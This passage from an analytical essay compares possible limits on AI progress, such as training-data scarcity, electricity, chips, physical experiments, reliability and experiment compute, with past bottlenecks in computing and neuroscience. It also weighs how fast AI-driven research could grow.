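The argument that a shortage of training text will limit AI most resembles the earlier arguments that failed. Like the case for spiking neurons, it treats a feature of one method as a requirement of the goal. The electricity limit more closely resembles the power wall. Companies have so far overcome it by spending more, but this time there is a rough date when doing so becomes very hard. The limits on chips and memory resemble the data-movement bottleneck, which was real and shaped every large machine but never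 stopped progress.

The need for physical experiments resembles the lack of measurements in neuroscience, the old bottleneck that held up best. More computing didn't help there, and much of the delay in medicine comes from waiting for living things to respond. Reliability is more like Werbos's value functions, where good-enough answers allowed a lot of progress. Such answers may achieve less this time, because a company can't dismiss its researchers while its AI still needs them to check its work.

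The roadmaps named no close equivalent to the shortage of computing for experiments. This bottleneck concerns how fast AI could improve itself. Even if AI labour is a poor substitute for computing, progress would not stop while companies keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing grows threefold a year, and research output could grow just as fast if AI labour is plentiful and experiments are small. But if every useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, experiments will grow along with the supply of chips, and the extra computing will not raise the limit on research output.
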